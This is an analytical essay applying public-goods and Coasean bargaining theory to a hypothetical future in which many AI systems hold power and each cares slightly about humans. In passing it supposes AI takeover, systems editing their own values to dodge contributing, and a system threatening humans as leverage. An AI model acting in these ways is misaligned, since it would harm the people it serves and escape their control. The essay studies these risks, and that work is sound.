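# Could Better Coordination Among AI Systems Solve the Free-Rider Problem in Caring for Humans?

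## Many AI systems that each care a little about humans

The free-rider problem occurs when a group underfunds something that all its members want, because each member can enjoy it without helping to pay. Economists use the idea to explain why markets supply too little national defence, street lighting and clean air. More recently, researchers who think about the long-run future have applied it to artificial intelligence. Suppose that many AI systems come to share power, and that each cares somewhat about human welfare but much more about other things. No system would then find it worthwhile to devote resources to human welfare alone, although each might prefer, by its own standards, that they all contributed. Large human groups have mostly dealt with this problem through taxes. Some researchers expect that advanced AI systems could manage without a tax, because they could negotiate with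 almost no effort, read one another's code and make promises that they cannot break. Others doubt that any of these abilities would address the underlying problem.

### Public goods and free-riding

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* defines a public good as non-rival, meaning one person's use leaves just as much for everybody else, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can shut out the people who did not pay. Paul Samuelson's 1954 definition rested on non-rivalry, and Richard Musgrave added non-excludability in 1959. Unlike a grain of rice, which has neither property, a streetlight has both. If Bob pays for one, his neighbour Sally can walk home by its light too. Someone free-rides when they value a public good but leave others to pay for it.

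In the encyclopedia's example, Bob and Sally each value a radio station at 100, and the station costs 150. Together they value it at 200, so it is worth building, and if they split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead. But if only one of them contributes, that person pays the full 150 and ends up 50 worse off, while the other listens for free.

| | Sally contributes | Sally does not contribute |
|---|---|---|
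| **Bob contributes** | Bob 25, Sally 25 | Bob −50, Sally 100 |
| **Bob does not contribute** | Bob 100, Sally −50 | Bob 0, Sally 0 |

Bob does better by holding back whether Sally contributes (100 against 25) or not (0 against −50). The same is true for Sally, so even if both fully understand the situation, neither pays and there is no station. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no party can gain by changing its own choice alone, yet it is worse for both than sharing the cost. Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma.

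A radio station is all or nothing, and for such goods the test is simple: the group gains from buying if the members' valuations add up to more than the cost. Many public goods come in larger or smaller amounts, and for these Samuelson worked out how much a group should buy. It should keep buying up to the point where the benefit of a little more, summed over all the parties, equals the cost of a little more:

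MB₁(G) + MB₂(G) + … + MBₙ(G) = MC(G)

Here G is the amount of the good, MBᵢ(G) is the most that party i would give up for one more unit, and MC(G) is what that unit costs. Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, calls this the fundamental rule of benefit-cost analysis, assuming that the taxes that fund the good do not distort anyone's choices. The rule adds the parties' benefits because they all enjoy the same unit. With bread, only the eater benefits, so every other term is zero and the rule reduces to the one that ordinary markets follow, as the economist James Buchanan points out in Econlib's *Pure and Impure Public Goods*.

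Samuelson's condition also shows how badly separate decisions can go wrong. A party acting for itself stops buying when its own benefit from one more unit falls to the unit's cost. If a thousand parties benefit equally, the group's benefit from one more unit at that point is still a thousand times the cost. The condition doesn't specify who should pay or how to find out what the benefits are.

The size of the group matters for another reason, which David Hume described in the eighteenth century in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*. Two neighbours, Hume wrote, can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each easily knows the other's mind and sees that the whole project will collapse if he fails to do his part. A thousand people could never do it, he thought, because they would find it hard to agree on so complicated a plan and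 harder still to carry it out, "while each seeks a pretext to free himself of the trouble and expense". In present-day terms, each of the two neighbours is pivotal, meaning that his decision settles whether the meadow is drained, whereas one person in a thousand is seldom pivotal.

Mancur Olson turned Hume's remark into a general theory in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that free-riding gets worse as groups grow, so in a democracy a small, tightly organised minority will often prevail over a large, loosely connected majority. Groups that hold together tend to offer their members private benefits, such as cheaper insurance for union members.

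In experiments, people cooperate more than this theory predicts. In a typical experiment, ten students receive €10 each and decide how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. If all give everything, each leaves with €20, but a student who gives nothing while the rest give everything leaves with €28. The theory predicts that no one will contribute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, total contributions usually reach 40 to 60 percent of the best possible level, then decline as the game is repeated, though never to zero. Contributions rise when people talk face to face, and some experiments have found that larger groups give more. The usual explanations are fairness, shame, and some people's willingness to cooperate as long as others do. We can't safely assume that AI systems share these motives, and the argument about AI systems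 mostly doesn't rely on them.

### A kingdom in which the nobles prefer a tax

Moral public goods are goods that people pay for because they want them to exist, even though they get nothing for themselves. For example, people in rich countries may want an end to poverty in distant ones. Defence and street lighting, by contrast, benefit the people who pay for them. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses the term in its essay *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) and credits it to the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

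Christiano imagines a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants, so the nobles together take about 90 percent of all income. Each noble cares as much about himself as about all the peasants put together. Welfare is logarithmic in income, so an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income.

Suppose a noble is deciding whether to give a peasant a dollar. The dollar is worth 1 to him and 10,000 to the peasant, who is 10,000 times poorer. But the noble gives any single peasant's welfare only a millionth of the weight he gives his own, so he values the gift at 10,000/1,000,000, or 0.01, and keeps the dollar. A tax that takes a dollar from every noble also costs him 1, but it sends a thousand dollars to the peasants, which he values at 10. He therefore votes for the tax, as does every other noble.

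The return shrinks as the peasants grow richer. If the proceeds are split equally among everyone in the kingdom, the nobles' preferred tax rate is about 45 percent, which leaves the two classes with equal total incomes. Christiano's example uses a 90 percent tax, which the nobles prefer only slightly to no tax.

Nobles would favour a tax but decline to give alone across a wide range of generosity, so the result doesn't depend on carefully chosen numbers. A noble would have to care a hundred times more about peasants before it made sense to give alone, and could care nearly ten times less and still favour a small tax. The two limits differ by a factor of a thousand, which is the number of nobles, and the range would be wider in a larger group of payers.

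Christiano was answering the libertarian economist David Friedman, who held that charity makes welfare politics unnecessary because, if almost everyone wants the hungry fed, someone will feed them. In the kingdom, every noble wants the peasants to be better off, but none of them helps. Forethought notes that Friedman's own father, Milton Friedman, had seen this problem. He wrote in 1962 that the sight of poverty distressed him and that "I am benefited equally whether I or someone else pays for its alleviation". He thought people might all be willing to contribute, provided that everyone else did.

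It is less certain whether actual people resemble the nobles. Governments negotiate with one another over pollution, infectious disease and weapons, and critics of Christiano's argument have asked why they do so little together about foreign aid. Perhaps most voters do not care much about poverty abroad. Christiano replied that international cooperation is weak in almost every area, so its weakness on foreign aid is poor evidence either way. Similarly, if AI systems left human welfare unfunded, an observer could not tell from that alone whether they were free-riding or indifferent.

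### From nobles to AI systems

The same structure applies if AI systems take the place of the nobles and humans take the place of the peasants. A system that values human welfare for its own sake benefits no matter which system provides the help, and its satisfaction takes nothing from the others. The systems that help also can't exclude the others from this benefit. Lighthouse keepers could at least collect fees at the harbour, but there is no similar way to charge for the satisfaction of knowing that humans are well. The one exception is a system that cares about being the helper. Forethought treats the warm glow of having contributed as a private good, since only contributors get it, and a system that valued nothing else would have no reason to free-ride.

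Suppose throughout that there are 1,000 AI systems and that securing human welfare takes 5,000 units of resources in total. Each system has a stake of 20 units, meaning that it would give up at most 20 units to have human welfare secured. A system that prefers that humans do well but would never trade anything for it has a stake of zero.

Together the systems value the good at 20,000 units, four times the 5,000 needed to provide it. If each contributed 5, each would be 15 units better off than with no human welfare at all. A system that provided the good alone would lose 4,980 units, so none would do so. But a system that contributed nothing while the other 999 provided the good would gain the full 20 units, so each would prefer to leave the joint effort to the others.

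The table for Bob and Sally doesn't show how the others would respond if one system backed out. Suppose that all 1,000 systems have agreed to pay 5 and one backs out, leaving the fund 5 units short. If the project collapses as a result, the defector loses the gain of 15 it would have had by paying. If the others make up the shortfall, each pays about 0.005 units more and the defector gains 5 by backing out. Whether backing out benefits the defector therefore depends on what the others would do, and they have an obvious reason to make up the shortfall, which Hume's neighbours could not do for each other so easily.

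In this example, the free-rider problem arises only when the cost is between 20 and 20,000. Below 20, any one system would provide the good by itself, and above 20,000 the good would not be worth providing even jointly. Some estimates put the cost of bare human survival at the low end. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, estimates that keeping humans alive would probably slow the industrial expansion of AI systems by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. A very small amount of concern could then prevent many of the deaths that such an expansion would otherwise cause, though Greenblatt does not expect it to do much against some other causes of death. *But why would the AI kill us?* similarly argues that, with costs this low, even tiny preferences for or against human survival would outweigh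 what the systems stood to gain by taking the resources. If so, mere survival may need no agreement, provided that at least one system that values it can secure it. A flourishing human world that keeps a real share of resources would require more from the systems, so the free-rider problem is more likely to arise.

The more basic dispute is whether AI systems would have any positive stake in human welfare. Christiano has argued that they could well have one, because humans devote more than a millionth of their resources to the preferences of weaker creatures, and it would be odd to feel sure that AI systems, which learn from human behaviour, will care a million times less. The website If Anyone Builds It, companion to a book that warns against building superintelligent AI, disagrees. Its page *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* answers "Not in the way that matters", because an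 AI could pick up preferences that look slightly human, but most such preferences would still not give humanity even a slightly good future. Another page, *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, argues that having many systems does not help if a thousand of them pursue a thousand different strange ends. Competition might also erode any small concern for humans by favouring systems that devote no resources to it.

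Coordination cannot settle this dispute, because it can combine the concern that AI systems already have for humans but cannot create concern where there is none. The rest of the discussion assumes that each system cares a little and asks whether the systems could act on that concern.

### Two views of what better coordination would do

Human groups can fail to make deals that would benefit all their members because finding the other parties, negotiating with them and checking on them afterwards takes time and money, and because promises are hard to trust. On the optimistic view, advanced AI systems might face few of these obstacles. They could exchange enormous numbers of offers using almost no time or money. They might show one another their code, so that each could verify the others' goals and what they will do. They might also be able to bind themselves, so that a system that had promised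 5 units could not later withhold them. Hume's two neighbours succeed partly because they know each other's minds and can easily settle on a plan, and on the optimistic view these abilities would let a thousand AI systems do the same.

The idea that AI systems could solve the free-rider problem by bargaining resembles Ronald Coase's argument that parties who can negotiate freely will reach an efficient outcome. Some writers on AI alignment argue more generally that it would be a stupid mistake for very intelligent systems to go on losing something they could all have, and that they would presumably notice. The Forethought essay describes an initial optimism about voluntary contracts, for much the same reasons. That optimism rested on the expectation that superintelligent AI would cut transaction costs and make commitments credible, and on the fact that funding the goods in question was plainly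 in everyone's collective interest.

They changed their minds because, they write, it proved "surprisingly difficult to get around the free-rider problem". They now think poor communication was never the main obstacle. This view rests on a distinction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws, between coordination problems and collective action problems. In a coordination problem, the parties want the same outcome but miss it for lack of information, as when two friends agree to meet at the cathedral and each goes to a different one. They could solve this with a phone call. In a collective action problem, such as free-riding, the parties' interests conflict, so communication only tells each of them more exactly what the others will do.

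In the running example, suppose the 1,000 systems can talk for free and know exactly how much each values the good. Each system then knows that the others value the good at 19,980 in total and that it needs only 5,000, which gives a system more reason to expect the others to fund it alone. Binding promises seem more powerful because they change what happens after a system agrees to contribute, but a system can still refuse to sign and gain 20 instead of 15 if the others fund the good. Forethought adds that new technology might even create new ways to free-ride. For instance, a system might edit its own values so that it no longer wants the good and nobody will ask it to contribute.

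An optimist could reply that if every system binds itself to contribute only if all the others do, the project depends on each of them, as it does with Hume's neighbours. The sceptic will then ask whether 999 systems, each with almost 15 units to gain from going ahead, would drop the project because one had refused. If they would go ahead anyway, a clever system will refuse to contribute. If they have bound themselves to drop it, a single miscalculation or odd preference among the thousand ends the project for everyone. Both sides can accept that AI systems will be very good at bargaining and at keeping promises. Their main disagreement seems to be over why a system would join an agreement when it could do better by staying out.

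Neither view rests on much direct evidence so far. Forethought reached its view by reviewing the known mechanisms for voluntary funding and modelling one of them. It says it is uncertain whether a suitable mechanism exists, and that it has looked less closely at procedures with several rounds, in which parties can see who has already paid. For now, it favours governments with the power to tax. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* raises a related doubt about catastrophic conflict between AI systems whose bargaining breaks down. It argues that developers cannot safely leave that problem for the systems to solve, even if the systems are aligned with their developers' aims. This is a reason not to assume that capable systems will reach good bargains, although preventing conflict is a different task from sharing costs.

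"Coordination" covers several jobs, and a system could be superb at one of them and no better than a human group at another. To fund human welfare by agreement, the 1,000 systems would have to:

- establish that there is a gain to share, with stakes that add up to more than the cost;
- find one another and bargain, without using up the gain in the process;
- divide the 5,000 units so that no system pays more than the good is worth to it;
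- learn what each system's stake really is, when a low stake may mean a low bill;
- get enough systems to sign, although each would rather that the others did;
- make the promises binding, in a way that the others can check before they act;
- collect the payments, and decide what to do about systems that never promised anything.

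## Adding up small stakes in human welfare

Better bargaining can help only if the systems' stakes add up to more than the cost of funding human welfare. With 1,000 systems and a cost of 5,000 units, the break-even stake is 5 units each. If every system has a stake of 4, the stakes total 4,000, and however the systems divide the cost, at least one must contribute more than human welfare is worth to it. By their own standards, they would be right to leave human welfare unfunded, and none of them would be free-riding.

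| Systems that care | Stake of each | Total stakes | Total minus the cost of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 4,000 | −1,000 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 | 15,000 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | −3,000 |
| 100 | 60 | 6,000 | 1,000 |

Stakes of 6 and 20 both pass, but by very different margins. At a stake of 20, any 250 systems together value the good at its full cost, so funding it would still be justified if the other three quarters of the group were indifferent. At a stake of 6, it takes 834 systems to reach that cost. If only a tenth of the systems care, a stake of 20 is far too small, and each of those hundred systems would need a stake above 50.

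### Forethought's spending model

The running example simply assumes that each stake is 20. Forethought starts a step earlier, with what the parties want, and works out how they would spend their wealth. Its model has people in mind, but nothing in the mathematics depends on that. Each party i can buy basics (xᵢ), such as food and shelter; private projects (yᵢ) that only it values, such as simulations of itself; and a shared good (g) that everyone values, such as new civilisations full of flourishing beings. Its utility is

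uᵢ = √xᵢ + 0.025yᵢ + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

The square root means that the first units of basics matter a great deal and each later unit matters less. The other two terms are linear, so the millionth unit is worth as much as the first. Every good costs $1 a unit, so a party values a dollar of private projects 5 billion times as much as a dollar of the shared good (0.025 divided by 5 × 10⁻¹²). Total wealth is $100 trillion.

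| Who owns the wealth | Basics | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion owners, uncoordinated | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion owners, coordinated | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Ten billion owners have $10,000 each. Acting separately, each buys basics until one more dollar of them adds only 0.025 to its utility, the same as a dollar spent on private projects. This happens at $400, and each owner spends the other $9,600 on private projects, because a dollar given to the shared good would add far less. But suppose the owners can agree that everyone gives a dollar whenever anyone does. Each owner's dollar then comes with $10 billion for the shared good, which adds 0.05 to its utility, twice what a dollar of private projects would add. The owners drop their private projects, cut basics to $100 each,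 and put the remaining $9,900 into the shared good. Each owner's utility rises from 260 to 505.

The result is close to all or nothing. With 4 billion owners, a coordinated dollar would add only 0.02 to each owner's utility, less than a private project would, so the shared good would get nothing however well they coordinated. With 6 billion owners, it would get about 98 percent of the wealth. The outcome depends on whether the number of parties exceeds the ratio between their private and shared values. For people, Forethought thinks ratios of a few thousand or a few million are quite plausible, and a few billion is somewhat plausible.

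In the running example, a system with a stake of 20 in a good that costs 5,000 values a unit spent on humans at 1/250 of a unit spent on itself. An agreement therefore needs more than 250 such systems, and 1,000 is plenty. If the ratio were one to a few thousand, 1,000 systems would be too few. Having enough systems is a demanding condition if power ends up with dozens or hundreds of them.

It also matters which systems count as separate parties. For agents who can't communicate, Forethought measures the benefit of cooperating as the number who hold the shared value divided by the number who hold the same private value. The same ratio seems right here. If a thousand copies of one model all pursue the same private goal, that goal is a shared good among them, so for this purpose they count as one party.

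### Other kinds of preference

Linear preferences produce the most dramatic results, and Forethought gives some reasons to take them seriously. Very rich parties will soon satisfy all their wants that have a limit, so wants without a limit will determine most of their spending. Parties with such wants may also accept riskier bets with higher returns, and so end up owning most of the resources. Still, Forethought is very unsure what preferences parties will have, and it tries several other kinds.

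Suppose that both private and shared goods have diminishing returns, so that utility is xᵢᵃ + kgᵇ, with a and b between 0 and 1 and k a positive constant. With N parties and total resources B, spending on the shared good satisfies

- one owner: a(B − g)ᵃ⁻¹ = kbgᵇ⁻¹
- N uncoordinated owners: N¹⁻ᵃ · a(B − g)ᵃ⁻¹ = kbgᵇ⁻¹
- N coordinated owners: N⁻ᵃ · a(B − g)ᵃ⁻¹ = kbgᵇ⁻¹

The left side is the benefit of one more unit of private spending, adjusted for the number of owners and whether they coordinate. A larger factor in front means less spending on the shared good. Suppose there are 1,000 owners, the value of both goods grows with the square root of spending (a = b = ½), and k = 0.1. A single owner would spend about 1 percent of all resources on the shared good, while 1,000 uncoordinated owners would spend about 0.001 percent in total and 1,000 coordinated owners about 91 percent. The uncoordinated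 owners spend the least because each is a thousand times poorer than the single owner and so has more pressing private wants. Spreading power among systems that fail to coordinate can therefore be worse for the shared good than leaving that power with one system that has the same preferences.

If private wants have a firm ceiling, a single owner can give more to the shared good than even a coordinated group. Suppose 1,000 parties share 10,000 units equally, and each has utility min(1, xᵢ) + kg, where xᵢ is its private spending, g is the total given to the shared good, and k = 0.0005. Private spending beyond the first unit is then worth nothing to a party. A single owner of all 10,000 units keeps 1 and gives 9,999, while the thousand owners keep 1 each and give 9,000 in total. Coordination doesn't raise that total, because if every party gave up its last private unit, each would lose 1 in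 utility and gain only 0.5 from the shared good. The shared good is still well funded in every version of this case, since wants with a ceiling leave so much over.

Finally, a party might devote a fixed share of its budget to shared goods whatever they cost. Forethought thinks people behave this way now, because those who learn that some charities do enormous good per dollar rarely shift private spending to charity. A deal that made the shared good effectively a thousand times cheaper would not change such a party's spending, but the deal may also be unnecessary. If each of the 1,000 systems held 1,000 units and spent half a percent of them on humans no matter what the others did, they would raise the 5,000 units without any agreement.

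In none of the cases that Forethought checked did coordination reduce spending on the shared good. Whether wider ownership helps is much less certain.

### Splitting one system into two

Multiplying 20 units by 1,000 systems gives the correct total when each system's stake is taken as given. But it can be misleading about what would happen if power were spread more widely, because a system's stake may depend on how much it owns.

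Suppose that one system owns a million units and would give up to 2 percent of them for human welfare. Its stake is 20,000, so it provides the 5,000 by itself. Now divide it into 1,000 systems with 1,000 units each and the same 2 percent rule. Each has a stake of 20, and the total is still 20,000. The division adds no concern for humans, but it creates a free-rider problem. In Forethought's model, by contrast, preferences are linear and a system's stake doesn't grow with its budget. The single owner's stake would also have been 20, so the division multiplies the total by a thousand.

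Economists can describe both cases, and everything between them, with the income elasticity of willingness to pay, which is the percentage by which someone's willingness to pay rises when their income rises by 1 percent. If this elasticity is a constant e, splitting a budget into n equal parts multiplies total willingness to pay by n¹⁻ᵉ. The total is therefore multiplied by n when e is 0 and unchanged when e is 1.

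For people, the answer seems to lie in between. In *Global Evidence on the Income Elasticity of Willingness to Pay*, Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2025) combined 396 studies that surveyed people on what they would pay for benefits from nature. They estimated an elasticity of about 0.6 (95 percent confidence interval roughly 0.5 to 0.7). At 0.6, splitting one budget in two raises the total by about 32 percent, and splitting it into a thousand raises it about sixteenfold. Their estimates for particular benefits range from about 0.4 for water purification and waste treatment to 0.9 for spiritual and religious values, which are perhaps the closest on the list to moral concern. At 0.9, a thousandfold split only doubles the total.

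These figures come from humans answering survey questions, and extrapolating them to a thousandfold difference in wealth is rough even for humans. Nobody knows the elasticity for AI systems. It could be above 1, if concern for humans is a luxury that a system takes up only once it is rich, and then splitting the wealth among many systems would shrink their total concern. *Income inequality and willingness to pay for environmental public goods* (Baumgärtner, Drupp and colleagues, 2017) finds that greater inequality lowers a society's willingness to pay for environmental goods if those goods and manufactured goods are substitutes, and raises it if they are complements. One system that owns everything is the extreme of inequality, so a wide spread of power increases total concern only if the systems regard more private wealth as a fair substitute for human welfare.

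### Whether the systems would care at all

This arithmetic fails if the stakes are zero. Christiano argues only that AI systems could have a tiny amount of kindness, since humans became slightly kind without anyone designing them to be. He adds that a mind with a great many loosely related preferences has many chances to include some kindness toward humans, and that developers train AI systems in settings where treating humans well is usually rewarded. He still thinks an AI takeover would have about an even chance of killing billions of people.

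In If Anyone Builds It, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say "caring a little" is the wrong way to picture an AI's values. They think those values might be a scattering of drives that resemble human ones and interact with each other, rather than a full set of human values with a low weight attached. They give several illustrations, none of them meant as a prediction. People who want to conserve nature would probably still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to conserve humans might likewise edit them to suit its other preferences. Or it might care about "free people getting what they want" and grant every wish that fits within a small energy budget, including someone's wish for the end of humanity. It might also count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous kind. Such a system would be willing to spend resources on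 something, but its stake in human welfare as humans understand it could be zero or negative.

Christiano answers that ordinary kindness includes paying attention to the beneficiary. Someone who tries to help a creature and finds that it hates the help will normally try something else or leave it alone, without needing any deep philosophy. Soares replies that even a willing helper can ruin weaker creatures by giving them what they ask for before they are wise enough to use it. Christiano's point seems strong against outcomes that humans would reject at once, such as the nematode paradise. It seems weaker against slow damage that people would accept at each step, and weaker still against a system whose concern was never about what humans want.

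Current behaviour doesn't settle the question. *If Anyone Builds It* warns that an AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time is not therefore 95 percent nice, since it might do so for many reasons that would no longer hold once it had far more options. Christiano is generalising from a single kind of intelligent creature. A confident estimate of the average stake, whether high or low, looks unjustified.

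Having more systems offers less insurance than one might hope. If Anyone Builds It, on its page about many AIs, accepts that if developers could make one AI in ten good, humanity might get a tenth of the universe through a deal the good ones struck, but it says developers are nowhere near that rate. The good tenth would also have to care a lot, since a hundred systems with stakes of 20 can't cover the cost. And if developers use similar methods and data, whatever goes wrong in one system will probably go wrong in most of them, so 1,000 systems provide far fewer than 1,000 independent chances.

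### Slight concern under competition

Even if AI systems care about humans at first, competition could erode that concern as they build successors, because a lineage that spends resources on humans has slightly less to grow with. Some writers on AI alignment therefore see a race between this selection and the systems' growing ability to coordinate. The systems may eventually coordinate well enough to stop the selection, but a great many generations of AI could pass first, and the systems would then agree to pursue whatever values had survived.

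How serious this is depends on how much a lineage gives up to help humans. A lineage that gives up a millionth of its resources each generation is only 0.1 percent smaller after a thousand generations than one that gives up nothing. If it gives up 2 percent, it falls to about 13 percent of its rival's size in a hundred generations. Selection should therefore remove the tiny kindness Christiano has in mind very slowly, and anything more generous much faster. A patient system could avoid even this loss by competing as hard as any other and helping humans later, once its position was secure. AI systems may also be able to copy their goals exactly into their successors, which would leave less variation for selection to act on.

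Waiting is possible only if humans survive in the meantime. In an all-out race, industry might heat the planet or strip its surface, and protecting people would then mean building shelters early, when resources are most valuable to the competitors. The cost of protection could therefore rise while the stakes shrank. In the running example, a group with stakes of 20 could lose up to three quarters of its caring systems before the total fell below the cost, while a group with stakes of 6 could lose only a sixth, or 166 systems. Systems that remove their own concern for humans to avoid contributing are a separate problem.

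### Other things the systems might share

Even AI systems with plenty of shared concern might direct it at something other than human welfare. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist who values benefits to the nation 100 times as much as benefits to the world. The nationalist would rather make a deal with 1 billion fellow nationals than with all 10 billion people, because the tenfold loss in participants is smaller than the hundredfold gain in value.

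AI systems could divide in the same way. In the running example, when all 1,000 systems give a unit each to human welfare, every system gets a benefit worth 4 units to it (1,000 divided by 250). Suppose the systems fall into ten families of 100, perhaps by developer, and the members of each family share a good that they value at a tenth of their private goods. A deal within the family then returns 10 units for every unit given. If the systems always want more of the family good, each system now gives up 10 units' worth of other benefits for every unit it gives to humans. Its stake in human welfare drops from 20 units to 2, which is below break-even, so humans get nothing from the coordination even though it works perfectly.

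Forethought points out that once parties can coordinate to pool their spending, how strongly they care about shared goods may matter less than which goods these are. Some could be worthless or bad, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that flourishing people are hardly ever the most efficient way to satisfy a preference that isn't specifically about flourishing people.

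One reply is that a family good might have a limit, like the private wants in the min(1, xᵢ) example, in which case the systems could fund it fully and still have resources left for a fixed project of 5,000 units. Another is that AI systems may be more likely to share a concern for humans than most other values, since almost all of them learn from human writing and developers train them to work for people. This second reply is a guess about what training instils, so it depends on who is right in the dispute between Christiano and his critics.

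Some systems might want humans to do badly, or want something that human welfare prevents. Samuelson's condition includes their negative stakes in the total. If 900 systems have stakes of 20 and the other 100 would each give up 100 units to stop the project, the total is 18,000 minus 10,000, or 8,000, and the project is still worth its cost. If the 100 would each give up 150, the total is only 3,000. Forethought expects directly opposed values to be uncommon among people, who mostly want different things and seldom want each other's goals to fail. The same may be true of AI systems with strange and unrelated goals, most of which would be indifferent to humans.

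A system could exploit other systems' concern for humans even if it doesn't dislike humans itself. Forethought warns that a group able to pool its resources for something it values may also be easier to threaten with something all its members dislike. It doubts that the threatened parties would end up worse off overall by their own standards, but thinks the arrangement could be bad for anyone who cares mainly about avoiding the worst outcomes. In the running example, a system that could credibly threaten humans would face a group willing to give up as much as 20,000 units to protect them, rather than scattered systems each willing to give up 20.

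## Bargaining with the other parties and what it costs

Even when their combined stakes exceed the cost, the systems still have to find one another and reach a deal. Much of the optimism about this step goes back to an argument in Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) about neighbours who interfere with each other.

### A farmer and a rancher

In Coase's example, cattle from a ranch stray onto the farm next door and destroy crops worth $1 a ton. A herd of one, two, three or four steers destroys 1, 3, 6 or 10 tons a year, so the third steer adds $3 of damage. If that steer would earn the rancher $2 and he is liable for damage, he won't keep it, because he would owe the farmer $3. If he isn't liable, the farmer can pay him $2.50 to give it up, which leaves both of them 50 cents better off. If the steer would earn $4, a liable rancher keeps it and pays the $3. A rancher who isn't liable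 also keeps it, because the farmer won't offer more than $3. The law affects which neighbour ends up richer but not the size of the herd.

Most economists at the time thought governments should deal with such harms by taxing them, banning them from certain places or making the owner liable. Coase's example suggested that the neighbours would find the most valuable use of the land by themselves, as long as bargaining cost them nothing.

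The economist George Stigler named this result the "Coase theorem" in 1966, and economists have disagreed about its content ever since. In *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, Medema (2020) defends a version in which rational parties who can transact at no cost will use resources efficiently, whoever holds the rights at the start. They will also settle on the same use whoever starts with the rights, provided differences in wealth don't affect how they value things or limit what they can offer.

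The rights must be clear, because nobody can buy or sell a permission until somebody has it. Coase's list of transaction costs includes finding out whom to deal with, telling them the terms, negotiating, drawing up the contract and checking that the others keep to it. He thought these costs were often high enough to prevent a deal, particularly over something like smoke, which can affect a vast number of people.

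The parties must also know what they are bargaining over. If transaction costs cover only meeting, haggling and paperwork, the theorem is false, as Medema explains, because parties with private information can bluff. A rancher who exaggerates what a steer is worth to him may lose a deal that would have helped both him and his neighbour. Medema therefore counts the cost of information as a transaction cost too, so that in a world without such costs everyone knows everything about everyone else. No actual bargain meets that standard, and he thinks economists should treat the theorem purely as a benchmark. Fast communication doesn't meet the standard either, because two AI systems could exchange a billion offers in a second without either learning what the other would accept.

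### Whether humans are a party at all

Coase's farmer can bargain whether or not the rancher is liable for crop damage, because he has a legal claim to damages if the rancher is liable and money to offer if not. Humans may have neither in a world that AI systems control.

If humans hold secure rights to the land, energy and materials they need, AI systems that want these resources must buy them, and humans can refuse to sell what they need to live. Human welfare then doesn't depend on whether any AI system cares about it. But if the AI systems hold the resources, humans must offer something in exchange, and they may own nothing the systems want. This is the most extreme failure of Medema's condition about wealth, because a party with nothing to offer can't affect the bargain, however much is at stake for it.

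In the running example, humans are beneficiaries of the bargain but not parties to it. The 1,000 systems bargain among themselves over how much of their own resources to give up, and would give at most 20,000 units in total. If securing human welfare required 25,000, an efficient bargain among them would not provide it, even if humans would have given everything they had, because efficiency here is judged only by the standards of those who have something to bargain with.

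### Why AI might make bargaining cheap

*Coasean Bargaining at Scale* makes the most developed case that AI could bring Coase's costless world closer. Krier, who leads the Frontier Policy Development team at Google DeepMind, wrote it in a personal capacity. Krier imagines each person having an AI agent that knows their preferences and can find, negotiate and enforce deals for them. For example, the agent of a family whose child has asthma could set a price for diesel trucks to enter their street. A delivery company's agent would pay it or choose a detour, whichever cost less. If a neighbour went into labour and needed a clear road to the hospital, everyone's agents could drop their prices at once. Automated escrow accounts and reputation systems would handle most of the enforcement, and agents could make millions of such deals in the background. A negotiation that costs $10,000 in legal fees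 today might cost pennies in computation.

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents could learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low marginal cost. Standard models of bargaining assume that people want to finish soon because their time is scarce. An agent's main constraint is computing power, so it can open negotiations months earlier, run many at once and keep going for longer. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, goes further and describes AI as already "collapsing" these costs.

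These writers are discussing agents that work for humans, which must first learn what their principals want. Shahidi and colleagues consider this a central design problem because people can't fully state their preferences and agents may misread the ones they do state. AI systems bargaining on their own behalf might skip this step, so their deals would take even less effort to reach.

Krier's agents also depend on the state, which Krier wants to stop planning and become a "framework guarantor" that defines property rights, runs courts and forbids catastrophic harms that no price could make acceptable. Krier accepts that easy bargaining cannot settle who should hold the rights to begin with, since a poor farmer may sell a factory the right to pollute simply because he needs the cash. Existing law would set the starting rights, and democratic politics would revise them. A thousand AI systems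 with no government over them would lack such a guarantor. A government with power over them might later abuse it, a problem Krier takes from the economist Daron Acemoglu's work on the "political Coase theorem".

### How much bargaining 1,000 systems can afford

In the running example, the deal gains each system 15 units, or 15,000 in all, before transaction costs. If those costs reach 15 units per system, the deal is no longer worth making. With stakes of 6 instead of 20, they would have to stay below 1 unit per system.

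The total resources used in bargaining depend heavily on which systems deal with each other directly. A group of n systems contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 systems need 499,500 links if every pair bargains. If each system deals only with a central hub, they need 1,000. If each link uses 0.05 units, the total is 24,975 units for bargaining in pairs and 50 units for bargaining through a hub.

| | Links | Total cost | Cost per system | Gain left from 15,000 |
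|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining in pairs | 499,500 | 24,975 | about 25 | −9,975 |
| Bargaining through a hub | 1,000 | 50 | 0.05 | 14,950 |

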